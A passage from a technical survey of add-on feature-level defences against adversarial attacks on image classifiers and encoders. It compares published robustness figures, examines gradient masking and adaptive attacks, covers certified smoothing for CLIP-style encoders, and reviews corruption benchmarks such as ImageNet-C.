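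The adaptive attack marks the activations that the filter flattens on the clean image, then searches for a perturbation that raises the loss without changing those activations. This is meant to use the perturbation budget where the filter has no effect. But the attack still computes its gradients through the flat bands, and it builds on ordinary PGD. At α = 0.20, it leaves 53.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 50.37% for unadapted APGD, so it is the weaker attack and provides no evidence about the images that survive APGD.

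The obvious test is a BPDA attack that replaces the filter with the identity function in the backward pass. This approximation suits MeanSparse unusually well because the filter's output never differs from its input by more than ασ. Amini and colleagues do not report this attack, or any adaptive attack on the large models that set the records.

One result suggests that MeanSparse masks gradients only mildly. With the filter added to a ResNet-18 that had ordinary training, APGD at 8/255 still reduced accuracy to 0.01% or less. K-winners-take-all, which hides gradients far more aggressively, had made even an ordinary network look partly robust. Even mild masking, though, could account for a gain of one or two points.

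On ImageNet, Swin-L with MeanSparse scored 61.78% under 50-step PGD, lower than its 62.12% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should be the stronger attack and give the lower accuracy, as it did by almost two points without the filter. The PGD figure may be a copying error, because ConvNeXt-L has the same 61.78%. If it is correct, AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples and the true gain from the filter is smaller than 2.6 points.

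### An adapter beside a frozen network

Unlike MeanSparse, which learns nothing, an adapter is a small module that researchers insert into a pretrained network and train while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to adversarial robustness, partly to save computation. The attack used in training can change a feature map inside the network instead of the pixels, so it doesn't have to send gradients all the way back to the image.

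The adapter sits at a later layer and consists of two small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. One is meant to produce the robust part of the features and the other the non-robust part. To separate the two parts, an auxiliary classifier on the robust part is trained to give the true label for both clean and attacked features. A second classifier, on the non-robust part, is trained to give the true label for clean features and the network's wrong answer for attacked ones. A further loss makes the robust features of a clean image and its attacked copy more similar to each other and less similar to the non-robust features. After training, only the autoencoder for robust features stays in the network.

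Wu and colleagues also tried updating the backbone, which is the original network, along with the adapter. With the backbone frozen, a training batch took 0.44 seconds, compared with 1.86 seconds for standard adversarial training. White-box attacks on three frozen backbones for CIFAR-10 gave these results at 8/255:

| Training of the backbone | Clean, without → with adapter | PGD, without → with adapter | AutoAttack, without → with adapter |
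|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% → 93.8% | 0% → 5.3% | 0% → 2.5% |
| Adversarial | 85.7% → 84.1% | 56.0% → 53.6% | 48.4% → 51.6% |
| Adversarial, with generated images | 92.9% → 92.1% | 74.7% → 73.7% | 67.9% → 72.2% |

The first row shows that an adapter of this kind cannot make an ordinary network robust. The adapter lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and leaves the network almost defenceless.

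On the adversarially trained backbones, the adapter raises accuracy under AutoAttack but lowers it under PGD. The pattern is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the adapter raised the best backbone's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.9% to 42.1% and lowered its PGD accuracy from 51.7% to 46.9%. A real improvement should normally appear under both attacks, so the adapter may be interfering with the particular losses AutoAttack uses.

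When the adapter was added to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 backbone, the L2 version of the C&W attack clearly began to miss adversarial examples that existed. Accuracy under C&W rose from 7.5% to 53.8%, but it was only 32.0% under PGD with an L2 budget of 1 and 27.1% under AutoAttack with the same budget. Wu and colleagues read the increase under C&W as better generalisation to unseen attacks.

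Wu and colleagues report much higher scores in what they call a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the backbone but not the adapter. An ordinary backbone with the adapter then scores 92.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 2.5% when the attacker can see both. They suggest encrypting the adapter to preserve this advantage. Secrecy would then provide nearly all of the protection, and an attacker who trained a similar adapter might recover much of the attack's effectiveness.

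One version of the adapter scored 97.9% under grey-box PGD and 94.3% on clean images, so the attack made the images easier to classify. A likely reason is that PGD uses the true label to decide how to change the image. An adapter trained on many images perturbed against the same fixed backbone can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

### Random changes to a channel's mean and spread

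A third kind of add-on has no parameters and acts at random. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, observed that attacks make images more alike in one respect: the mean and standard deviation of each channel vary less from image to image. Their module, FSU, adds variation back. For each image and channel it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations, and draws new ones:

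μ̂ = μ + α · e₁ · Σ_μ,  σ̂ = σ + β · e₂ · Σ_σ

Here e₁ and e₂ are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, Σ_μ and Σ_σ measure how much the means and deviations vary across the current batch of images, and α and β set the strength of the noise. The module then rescales each activation z to fit:

ẑ = σ̂ · (z − μ) / σ + μ̂

For example, a channel might have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If the draws change these to 2.5 and 0.8, an activation of 3.5 becomes 0.8 × 1.5 + 2.5 = 3.7.

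Wang and colleagues describe this as reconstructing the attacked features. The module restores the features' overall spread, but it can't recover a particular image's original features, because the noise is centred on the attacked mean and contains no information about the clean one. The result also depends on the other images in the batch. A batch of one image has no variation, so the module does nothing.

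FSU can run during training, during use, or both. In a test on handwritten digits, using it only in training gave about the same robustness as leaving it out, so the reported benefit comes from its random step during use. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and FSU at both stages scored 91.56% on clean images and 68.98% under ten-step PGD, compared with 92.24% and 5.27% without FSU. Stochastic activation pruning had also looked robust until Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging over its random draws.

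The main FSU experiments average accuracy over ten trials, which makes the measurement steadier but doesn't help the attacker. The attacks include the module, but Wang and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over its random draws. The 68.98% is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and Wang and colleagues say that ordinarily trained networks with FSU don't withstand powerful attacks.

The module was also inserted into adversarially trained networks without retraining them. For a TRADES network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.1% and accuracy under C&W rose from 0.4% to 63.8%. This version of C&W looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so it tends to stop just across the decision boundary, where a random shift can easily push the image back. The 63.8% figure doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who moves the image a little further past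 the boundary or averages over the noise.

The improvement is smaller under AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues call it very limited. They fine-tuned an adversarially trained network with FSU at 15 combinations of α and β. Without the module, the network had 84.03% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under AutoAttack. The best combination scored 83.01% and 47.10%, a gain of 0.28 points under AutoAttack and a loss of 1.02 points on clean images. Seven of the 15 combinations lowered AutoAttack accuracy, one of them to 45.41%.

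### Large pretrained models

Add-on filters would be most useful for models that are too expensive to retrain. Wu and colleagues tried their adapter on DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which later layers combine by self-attention. Their adapter added one transformer layer with about 8 million parameters. They report 80.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 70.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255, slightly more than the 69.8% of a much larger adversarially trained model.

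That comparison is among the grey-box results. If the attacker couldn't see the adapter, the 70.8% isn't comparable with white-box figures. The difference can be large, as the fall from 92.8% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 shows.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* takes another approach and offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a result against known attacks. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, protect image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other systems use for search, classification or conversation. The method is a form of randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and averages the encoder's outputs, each scaled to length 1:

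f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ]

The guarantee depends on how stable the encoder already is under noise. Let S be ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the original. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε in the L2 norm, then

cos( f̂(x′), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

whenever Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the average similarity under noise is 0.9, so that S is 0.95, and σ is 0.5. For an attack of size 0.25, the formula gives 2Φ(1.645 − 0.5) − 1, or about 0.75. The similarity stays above 0.5 for any attack up to a size of 0.485, which Xia and colleagues call the certified radius.

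Ordinary encoders are not very stable under noise, so the method adds two modules around the frozen encoder. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the picture first, and a smaller network then refines the features. One of the second network's losses pushes its correction towards zero when there is no noise, so that it learns not to disturb clean features. With σ at 0.5, the modules had these effects on ImageNet pictures:

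| Encoder | Average certified radius, without → with modules | Similarity certified above 0.5 at ε = 0.5, without → with modules |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 → 0.455 | 0% → 37.2% of images |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 → 0.514 | 0% → 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 → 0.363 | 0% → 22.0% |

These radii are small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.455 can change all of them by only about 0.3 of a step on the usual scale of 255, compared with four steps under the standard ImageNet budget.

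A certified similarity of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee the right answer, or even an unchanged one. Xia and colleagues work out what a picture search would need. If the best caption has similarity a₁ to the image, a competitor has similarity a₂, and the two captions have similarity ρ to each other, the order is safe only while the attacked features keep a similarity to the clean ones above

√( 1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

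With invented but plausible values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.70, this threshold is 0.998. The similarity under noise alone was 0.9 in the example above, so the caption would have no certificate, even though the features have a certified radius of 0.485. If the original answer was wrong, a certificate would only guarantee that the wrong answer stays the same. For a chatbot that writes text from the features, a bound on similarity doesn't limit what the text may contain.

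Attacking the features directly shows how much protection remains beyond the certificate. When CLIP with the modules was attacked with APGD, feature similarity stayed above 0.5 for every image at an L2 size of 1, for 58.2% of images at size 4, and for 5.4% at size 8. With plain PGD, the share at size 8 was 79.8%, about fifteen times as high, so a test with PGD alone would have overstated the protection.

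### A purifier trained to leave clean features alone

FSR lowered clean accuracy because, according to its designers, it also alters features that were never attacked. Its losses include no term to prevent this. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) adds such a term to its training loss.

Their task is to find defects in industrial products from a handful of pictures of good ones. A frozen vision transformer, DINOv2, describes each patch of a picture with 384 numbers. The detector compares every patch with the patches of the reference pictures and takes the distance to the nearest match as a sign of a defect. The purifier h is a small network that adds a learned correction to the features p of each patch. It starts with a correction of exactly zero, and training then minimises

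average of ‖h(p̃) − p‖² + average of ‖h(p) − p‖²

where p̃ holds the features of the same patch after an attack or added noise. The first term teaches the purifier to undo the damage, and the second penalises any change to clean features. A second defence shifts the picture by a few pixels in eight ways and takes the median of the distance maps, since an attack fitted to one grid of patches works less well on another.

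The results use AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen defective picture a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%, and an attack can push the figure lower by reversing the order. With four reference pictures and a budget of 8/255, the figures for three sets of product images were:

| Data | Clean, without → with both defences | PGD-20, without → with both defences | Adaptive attack, with both defences |
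|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% → 97.7% | 25.8% → 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% → 89.5% | 24.9% → 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% → 76.3% | 32.1% → 59.4% | 55.4% |

The detection gain comes from the purifier. Under PGD-20, the purifier alone scored 78.4% on MVTec-AD and 62.5% on VisA, while the shifts alone scored 53.7% and 46.5%. The shifts mainly help locate the defect in the image.

Detection on clean images suffers little, which is the purpose of the second loss term. However, Khan and Krawczyk compare only the purifier and the shifts, not a purifier trained without that term. The term can protect only features like those in the few reference pictures. A measure of how well the detector locates defects in clean MPDD images fell from 90.5% to 84.4%.

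The adaptive attack is more thorough than those on MeanSparse or FSU. It computes gradients through the purifier, averages them over ten random shifts, and uses BPDA for the shift. It lowers the result on MVTec-AD by nine points and leaves the detector on MPDD only slightly better than guessing. It may still be too weak, because on VisA it did less damage than ordinary PGD, and an attacker who knows more should never do worse. All these attacks also rely on a small network that approximates the detector's distance scores, because the nearest-patch search gives poor gradients. An attack that follows the real distances more closely could lower the results further.

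## How much clean accuracy do the modules cost under the same test?

Most modules lower clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points, far less than adversarial training itself, which lowers the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points. When Gonçalves and colleagues compared seven modules in 18 settings, the average drop ranged from 0.3 points for A3 to 2.3 for FTA2C. But several modules added little robustness, and two of them reduced AutoAttack accuracy in every setting.

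### One test for seven modules

Gonçalves and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes). They used three training methods: ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Each of the 18 combinations had its own baseline. They trained every network for 100 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the test attacks used the same limit.

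Most of the modules come with their own training losses, though FPCM does not, so a difference from the baseline is usually the joint effect of the filter, the losses and any added capacity. These are the differences for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in points of clean accuracy and then of AutoAttack accuracy:

| Module | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 85.04% / 44.28% | 84.02% / 46.98% | 81.92% / 45.88% |
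| CAS | −2.59 / −0.88 | −0.83 / −1.86 | −1.03 / −2.13 |
| CIFS | −4.42 / −0.63 | −2.68 / −1.59 | −0.91 / −1.82 |
| FSR | −2.26 / +1.64 | −0.56 / +0.52 | +1.29 / +0.28 |
| FPCM | +0.47 / +1.86 | −0.29 / +1.69 | −1.00 / −2.42 |
| EMFF | −3.22 / +1.56 | −0.62 / +0.15 | +0.21 / −0.27 |
| FTA2C | −2.69 / +1.14 | −0.05 / +1.70 | +0.24 / −0.19 |
| A3 | −0.67 / +3.00 | −0.25 / +2.29 | +0.77 / +1.41 |

Whether a module raises or lowers clean accuracy can depend on the training method. With ordinary adversarial training, only FPCM raised clean accuracy. With MART, FPCM lowered both measures, while FSR, EMFF, FTA2C and A3 raised clean accuracy. MART has the lowest clean accuracy of the three baselines, so a module may have more to recover there.

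The network and the data matter just as much. With ordinary adversarial training throughout, the other five combinations gave these changes:

| Module | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | −1.14 / −1.56 | −0.78 / −1.14 | −0.73 / −1.33 | −1.48 / −1.23 | −1.31 / −1.43 |
| CIFS | −1.61 / −1.59 | −2.62 / −0.85 | −0.96 / −1.07 | −1.70 / −0.69 | −1.06 / −1.70 |
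| FSR | −0.50 / +0.62 | −0.42 / +0.68 | −0.83 / −1.42 | −2.17 / +0.18 | −3.14 / +0.49 |
| FPCM | −0.44 / −0.82 | +0.79 / +2.99 | −1.30 / +0.29 | −4.62 / +0.79 | +2.14 / +1.01 |
| EMFF | −1.47 / +0.92 | −2.09 / +2.76 | −2.38 / +2.52 | −1.84 / +1.01 | −2.66 / +0.66 |
| FTA2C | −1.21 / −0.08 | −3.14 / +0.56 | −1.64 / −1.63 | −1.71 / −1.12 | −2.90 / +0.14 |
| A3 | −0.93 / +3.44 | −1.76 / +3.10 | −0.21 / +3.98 | +0.77 / +1.83 | −0.86 / +1.64 |

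FPCM has the least predictable effect of the modules. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4.6 points but raised the wide network's by 2.1. On CIFAR-100, FSR raised AutoAttack accuracy with the small network and lowered it with the large one.

Over all 18 settings, the results were:

| Module | Clean, average change | Clean, range | Settings where clean accuracy fell | AutoAttack, average change | Settings where AutoAttack accuracy rose |
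|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | −1.22 | −2.68 to −0.09 | 18 | −1.25 | 0 |
| CIFS | −1.72 | −4.42 to −0.31 | 18 | −1.11 | 0 |
| FSR | −1.68 | −4.75 to +1.29 | 16 | +0.21 | 14 |
| FPCM | −0.67 | −4.62 to +2.14 | 13 | +0.50 | 12 |
| EMFF | −0.93 | −3.22 to +1.78 | 13 | +1.32 | 17 |
| FTA2C | −2.29 | −5.49 to +0.24 | 17 | +0.13 | 11 |
| A3 | −0.34 | −2.10 to +2.98 | 13 | +2.28 | 18 |

Clean accuracy fell in 108 of the 126 comparisons in this table, and both measures rose in only 15. A3 has the best averages and the highest AutoAttack accuracy in 16 of the 18 settings. EMFF has the highest in the other two, which both use the wide network on Tiny ImageNet. In the one trained with TRADES, EMFF also lowered clean accuracy less than A3 did.

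Gonçalves and colleagues explain A3's drops in clean accuracy much as FSR's designers explain theirs: clean images contain few harmful activations, so attenuating them helps less. That doesn't account for the five settings in which A3 raised clean accuracy, four of them with MART. The training losses may have caused those gains, since they change the whole network.

The comparison also includes RiFT, which retunes a trained network instead of adding a module. It raised clean accuracy in 17 of 18 settings, with an average gain of 1.1 points across all 18. It also raised AutoAttack accuracy by an average of 0.6 points.

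### Compared with the cost of adversarial training

*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports 95.20% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Gonçalves and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline has 85.04%, so adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 10.2 points. The two figures come from different groups with different training settings, so the difference could easily be a point more or less. A3 lowers clean accuracy by a further 0.7 points and CIFS by a further 4.4.

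For each point of clean accuracy lost, adversarial training gains much more robustness than most modules do. It gains 4.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy, assuming the ordinary network has practically no robustness. In the same setting, FSR gains 0.7 points, EMFF 0.5 and FTA2C 0.4. A3 is the exception, with a gain of 4.5 points.

This ratio makes adversarial training look better than it should, because the first points of robustness reduce clean accuracy the least. A harder test is to compare the modules with a change in the training loss. Switching the plain ResNet-18 from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 1.02 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.70. CAS, CIFS, FSR, EMFF and FTA2C all did worse than this on both measures. Only FPCM, which raised clean accuracy, and A3 had an advantage over the switch. On Tiny ImageNet, however, TRADES lowered the AutoAttack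 accuracy of both plain networks, so switching the loss doesn't always help.

### The gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack

A module's apparent value depends on the attack, and for A3 the difference is unusually large. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 minus accuracy under AutoAttack, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Module | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 4.61 | 6.24 |
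| CAS | 6.62 | 6.12 | 7.42 |
| CIFS | 7.65 | 6.19 | 8.18 |
| FSR | 5.53 | 4.17 | 6.34 |
| FPCM | 3.78 | 4.47 | 5.91 |
| EMFF | 5.20 | 4.96 | 5.98 |
| FTA2C | 6.61 | 4.31 | 6.95 |
| A3 | 11.38 | 5.83 | 11.76 |

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack as a sign of gradient masking, since a truly robust model should lose little. A drop shows that PGD-20 missed adversarial examples, but blocked gradients are only one possible cause. PGD may also take too few steps, or follow a usable gradient towards the wrong objective.

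Large gaps also occur without a module. In Bu and colleagues' results, a ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT, a method that gives training images different weights, scored 54.76% under PGD-20 and 31.25% under AutoAttack, a gap of 23.5 points, which is twice A3's.

A3's extra gap comes from its filter. With the filter switched off, the same trained network has a gap of 4.84 points, equal to the baseline's. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowers A3's accuracy by only 1.65 points, so the number of steps isn't the main problem.

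A likelier cause is that the filter shrinks the class scores. PGD follows the gradient of the ordinary classification loss, which for true class y is

∇L = Σ pⱼ (∇sⱼ − ∇s_y), summed over the wrong classes j

The attack moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability pⱼ. Suppose the true class has a score of 4, one rival has 3 and the other eight classes have 0. The rival then holds 72% of the probability given to wrong classes, and most of the gradient points towards it. If the filter halves every score, the ranking stays the same but the rival's share falls to 36%. PGD then spreads its push across all nine wrong classes instead of concentrating on the one it could reach most easily.

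The confidence figures fit this explanation. Under PGD-20, average confidence in wrong answers was 61.9% for the baseline, 41.7% with A3 attenuating the features, and 85.8% with A3 amplifying them. The gap is large only in the attenuating version, and is 4.46 points in the amplifying one. Gonçalves and colleagues present the lower confidence as a gain in reliability, but it may also be what weakens PGD. An attacker could test this by multiplying the scores by a constant before computing the loss.

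Halving the scores would not affect AutoAttack's DLR loss or its FAB attack, because both ignore scale. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), FAB resists gradient masking for this reason and because it needs no step size. If scale is the whole explanation, the PGD figure for A3 is misleading but the AutoAttack gain is sound. The TRADES column supports this, since A3 gained 2.29 points under AutoAttack with a gap only 1.2 points wider than the baseline's.

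There are more direct checks for masking. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) concluded that two other defences masked gradients because black-box attacks did more damage than AutoAttack's white-box attacks. A3 passes that check. The 2024 paper also ran a stronger AutoAttack, with 200 steps instead of 100 and ten random restarts for two of the attacks. Gonçalves and colleagues report no such run for A3.

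### Other groups' results

Three of the seven modules look better in their designers' tests than in Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison, at least on clean accuracy or robustness. For ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the changes in clean and AutoAttack accuracy were:

| Module | Designers' own test | Kim and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | +2.52 / a gain | +0.76 / +0.12 | −2.59 / −0.88 |
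| CIFS | −0.70 / +2.20 | −5.15 / −0.17 | −4.42 / −0.63 |
| FSR | −3.56 / +2.30 | (designers) | −2.26 / +1.64 |
| FPCM | −2.23 / +1.84 | – | +0.47 / +1.86 |

The evidence against CIFS is the most consistent. Two groups found that it lost four to five points on clean images and gained nothing under AutoAttack. The 2.20-point gain reported by its designers, Yan and colleagues, is less certain than it looks because they used only 2,000 images and two of AutoAttack's four attacks. They also compared the networks at the end of training, which favours CIFS.

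The groups agree that CAS does not improve robustness, but they disagree about its effect on clean accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' re-test, CAS raised clean accuracy by 2.17 points and lowered accuracy under their shortened AutoAttack by 1.30 points. Kim and colleagues also tested Xie and colleagues' feature denoising block, which Gonçalves and colleagues left out. The block raised clean accuracy by 0.12 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.46 points, both too little to distinguish from chance.

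On ResNet-18, FPCM improved robustness by almost the same amount in both tests but had opposite effects on clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10, however, Bu and colleagues measured robustness gains under AutoAttack of 0.44 points with ordinary adversarial training and 0.58 with TRADES, while Gonçalves and colleagues measured losses of about 0.8 points with both. Bu and colleagues averaged five runs.

For FSR, the two groups agree closely on how clean accuracy changes in the wide network on CIFAR-10, except with MART:

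| Setting for FSR | Clean, designers | Clean, re-run | Ensemble, designers | Ensemble, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, adversarial training | −0.47 | −0.50 | +1.84 | +1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, TRADES | +0.82 | +0.53 | +2.07 | +0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, MART | +0.40 | −0.48 | +1.29 | +0.91 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, adversarial training | +0.64 | −2.17 | +1.68 | +0.03 |
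| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, TRADES | −0.88 | −4.18 | +2.02 | −0.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, MART | −0.19 | −2.20 | +2.53 | −0.90 |

Ensemble accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W. On Tiny ImageNet, the modules' designers reported a clear gain in robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under the same test, clean accuracy falls by two to four points and ensemble accuracy does not improve.

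FSR's clean accuracy also depends heavily on one detail of its separation loss. The published version trains the suspect features to indicate the likeliest wrong class. In their supplement, Kim and colleagues instead trained those features to give every class the same probability. On CIFAR-10, this version of ResNet-18 had 85.16% clean accuracy and 47.90% ensemble accuracy, compared with 81.46% and 48.34% for the published version and 85.02% and 45.51% for the plain network. The published version was therefore 0.44 points more robust than the alternative, but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. Kim and colleagues chose it because it was the most robust, and they give no AutoAttack figure for the alternative.

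### A stronger baseline matches A3

Differences between the groups' baselines are as large as the modules' gains. Bu and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 has nearly the same clean accuracy as Gonçalves and colleagues' baseline, but its AutoAttack accuracy is three points higher:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gonçalves and colleagues | 85.04% | 44.28% |
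| The same with A3 | 84.37% | 47.28% |
| Adversarial training, Bu and colleagues | 85.13% | 47.42% |
| TRADES, Gonçalves and colleagues | 84.02% | 46.98% |
| The same with A3 | 83.77% | 49.27% |
| TRADES, Bu and colleagues | 84.43% | 49.55% |

With both training methods, Bu and colleagues' plain network slightly outperforms Gonçalves and colleagues' network with A3 on both measures. Bu and colleagues trained for 120 epochs instead of 100, with a lower initial learning rate and a stronger penalty on large weights. Better training settings alone might therefore provide part of A3's gain, as early stopping did for CIFS. Gonçalves and colleagues don't say whether they tested the last epoch or the best one. Training A3 with Bu and colleagues' settings would show whether the two gains add up.

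The pattern is less clear for WRN-34-10. Bu and colleagues' plain network with adversarial training scored 85.32% on clean images and 51.43% under AutoAttack, while A3 reached 86.64% and 51.62%.

### Errors and missing checks

Gonçalves and colleagues designed A3, one of the modules in the comparison. They chose its settings by testing it on ResNet-18 with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the same setup as in their headline result. They ran the other modules with the settings recommended by their designers. FSR's designers had used the same training schedule, but those of CIFS and FPCM had trained ResNet-18 for 120 epochs instead of 100. A3 may therefore have an advantage over some of the other modules, even if the researchers ran every test fairly.

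They also report no repeated training runs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues, who repeated theirs, found a standard deviation of 0.34 points in clean accuracy for HFDR. If the runs here vary as much, two runs of the same network would typically differ by about half a point, and sometimes by a whole point. Of the 126 changes in clean accuracy, 49 are smaller than one point. The seven modules in each setting also share a single baseline, so an unusually good baseline run would make all of them look worse. Chance can't explain why CAS and CIFS lost accuracy in all 18 settings, but it could determine the order of modules that differ by half a point.

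Some of the results are probably copying errors. With MART and WRN-34-10, all seven of RiFT's figures for CIFAR-10 are identical to those with TRADES, and all seven for CIFAR-100 are identical to those with ordinary adversarial training. FTA2C has a similar problem on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18, where it looks like one trained network was tested twice. Its clean accuracy is 48.62% with both adversarial training and TRADES, its AutoAttack accuracy is 15.30% with the first and 15.32% with the second, and no other figure differs by more than 0.3 points. Leaving out the suspect rows hardly changes the averages for either method.

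None of the modules was tested against an attack designed for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines, calls tests without such attacks "of very limited utility". For example, AutoAttack doesn't target the provisional guesses in CAS and CIFS, so both could be even less robust than the comparison suggests.

It's also unclear whether A3 is still random after training. FSR holds the noise in its Gumbel softmax constant once training ends. A3 also uses a Gumbel softmax, but Gonçalves and colleagues don't say whether they do the same. If the noise remains, an attacker should average gradients over it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tests randomised defences separately and repeats each evaluation five times. Noise probably doesn't explain A3's large PGD gap, because the version that sets the masked channels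 to zero uses the same mask and has a gap of only 4.47 points.

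## Do the modules also help with ordinary image noise?

Filters built for noisy photographs help with noise, and one of them, WaveCNet, also raises clean accuracy. There is much less evidence about modules built against attacks. Most of these modules rely on adversarial training, which by itself makes a network more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on foggy ones.

### How the benchmarks work

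*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C does the same for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions it hasn't seen.

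Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of a reference network. If E₍s,c₎ is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ E₍s,c₎(network) / Σₛ E₍s,c₎(reference)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over all the corruptions, usually multiplied by 100, and lower is better. On ImageNet-C the reference is AlexNet, an early convolutional network. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, largely because it makes fewer errors on any image. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative measure, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105 on it, so corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more than it lowers AlexNet's.

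The score also depends on which corruptions are in the benchmark. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that some corruptions overlap, meaning that a network robust to one tends to be robust to the other. The file format affects the score too, because the published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so every corrupted image is also compressed. One network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when researchers applied the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published files.

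All of these scores are averages, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst case:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget )

A network that misclassifies one in a thousand slightly noisy copies of every image is 99.9% accurate on such noise, but its robust accuracy is zero if those copies lie within the attacker's budget. A network can also pass the adversarial test but fail on images with severe noise or fog, because these change pixels by far more than 8/255.

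### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

The two kinds of robustness are connected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane at some distance d from the image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in every direction, but only the movement towards the plane matters, and that also has standard deviation σ. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

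d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, away. An attacker can find an error at less than a twentieth of that distance.

In real networks, the nearest error that PGD could find was close to the distance this formula predicts for most test images. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The match can still be poor for a single image. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong class at only 0.024.

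A theorem gives a firmer result for images that are already noisy. If any classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an input it misclassifies. Raising this bound from 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about three in ten million.

Ford and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several defences that had already failed against better attacks, including the guided denoiser that Athalye and Carlini broke, and none improved accuracy in noise. But a defence that works can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits withstands small perturbations, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round pixels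 to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

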